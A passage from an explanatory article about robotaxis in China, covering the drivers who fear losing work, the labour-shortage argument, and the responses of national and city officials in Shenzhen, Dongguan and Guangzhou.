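Drivers there don't expect to work alongside the robotaxis for long. Cheng Yonggang, a 53-year-old who moved from factory work to driving, told Langley that robotaxis would "steal our business". He works 12-hour days for 11,000 to 12,000 yuan a month and supports his mother. Zeng Liqiang, who drives for a premium service, was calmer because he thought some customers wanted a human driver and wouldn't yet trust a robot. Analysts also expect some displacement. On the day XPENG announced rides with an empty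 driver's seat, Zeng Zhiling of the consultancy GlobalData told Global Times that regulators needed to consider the effect on human drivers.

A more hopeful argument is that China will soon be short of workers. This is convincing for the three-wheeled delivery vans in Qingdao, where many drivers are in their sixties and few young people want to replace them. It may also apply to some taxis, since one Guangzhou company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it recruits drivers almost all year round. But the average ride-hailing driver is about 40 and has two decades of work ahead, so a labour shortage in 2045 would come too late to help if he loses work in 2028.

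### What are officials doing about it?

Chinese officials want a robotaxi industry but fear protests. The national economic plan released in March 2026 calls for preventing large-scale unemployment. In April a cybersecurity watchdog went further, telling developers in a draft document not to use AI with the aim of replacing human workers. If regulators enforced that literally, they would struggle to license any robotaxi, but cities have continued to promote them. On 1 July, Shenzhen brought in rules that let its government approve robotaxi pilots across the city, a few weeks after warning that it had too many ride-hailing drivers.

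Local governments have mostly given drivers advice. In September 2026 Dongguan, next to Guangzhou, told prospective drivers to consider how driverless cars might affect the trade and not to take on large debts, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *运力已趋于饱和！东莞发布上半年出租汽车市场运行监测信息* (2026). This is sensible advice for somebody about to borrow money for a car, but it does little for the city's 159,390 existing licence holders.

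Neither XPENG nor Guangzhou appears to have announced retraining, compensation or reserved jobs for drivers who lose work to robotaxis. With 100 cars on the road, drivers have lost little work so far. XPENG plans to sell its cars to taxi companies, so those companies could be the ones to decide whether a driver like Mr Liu gets a job at the depot when his company buys its first robotaxis.
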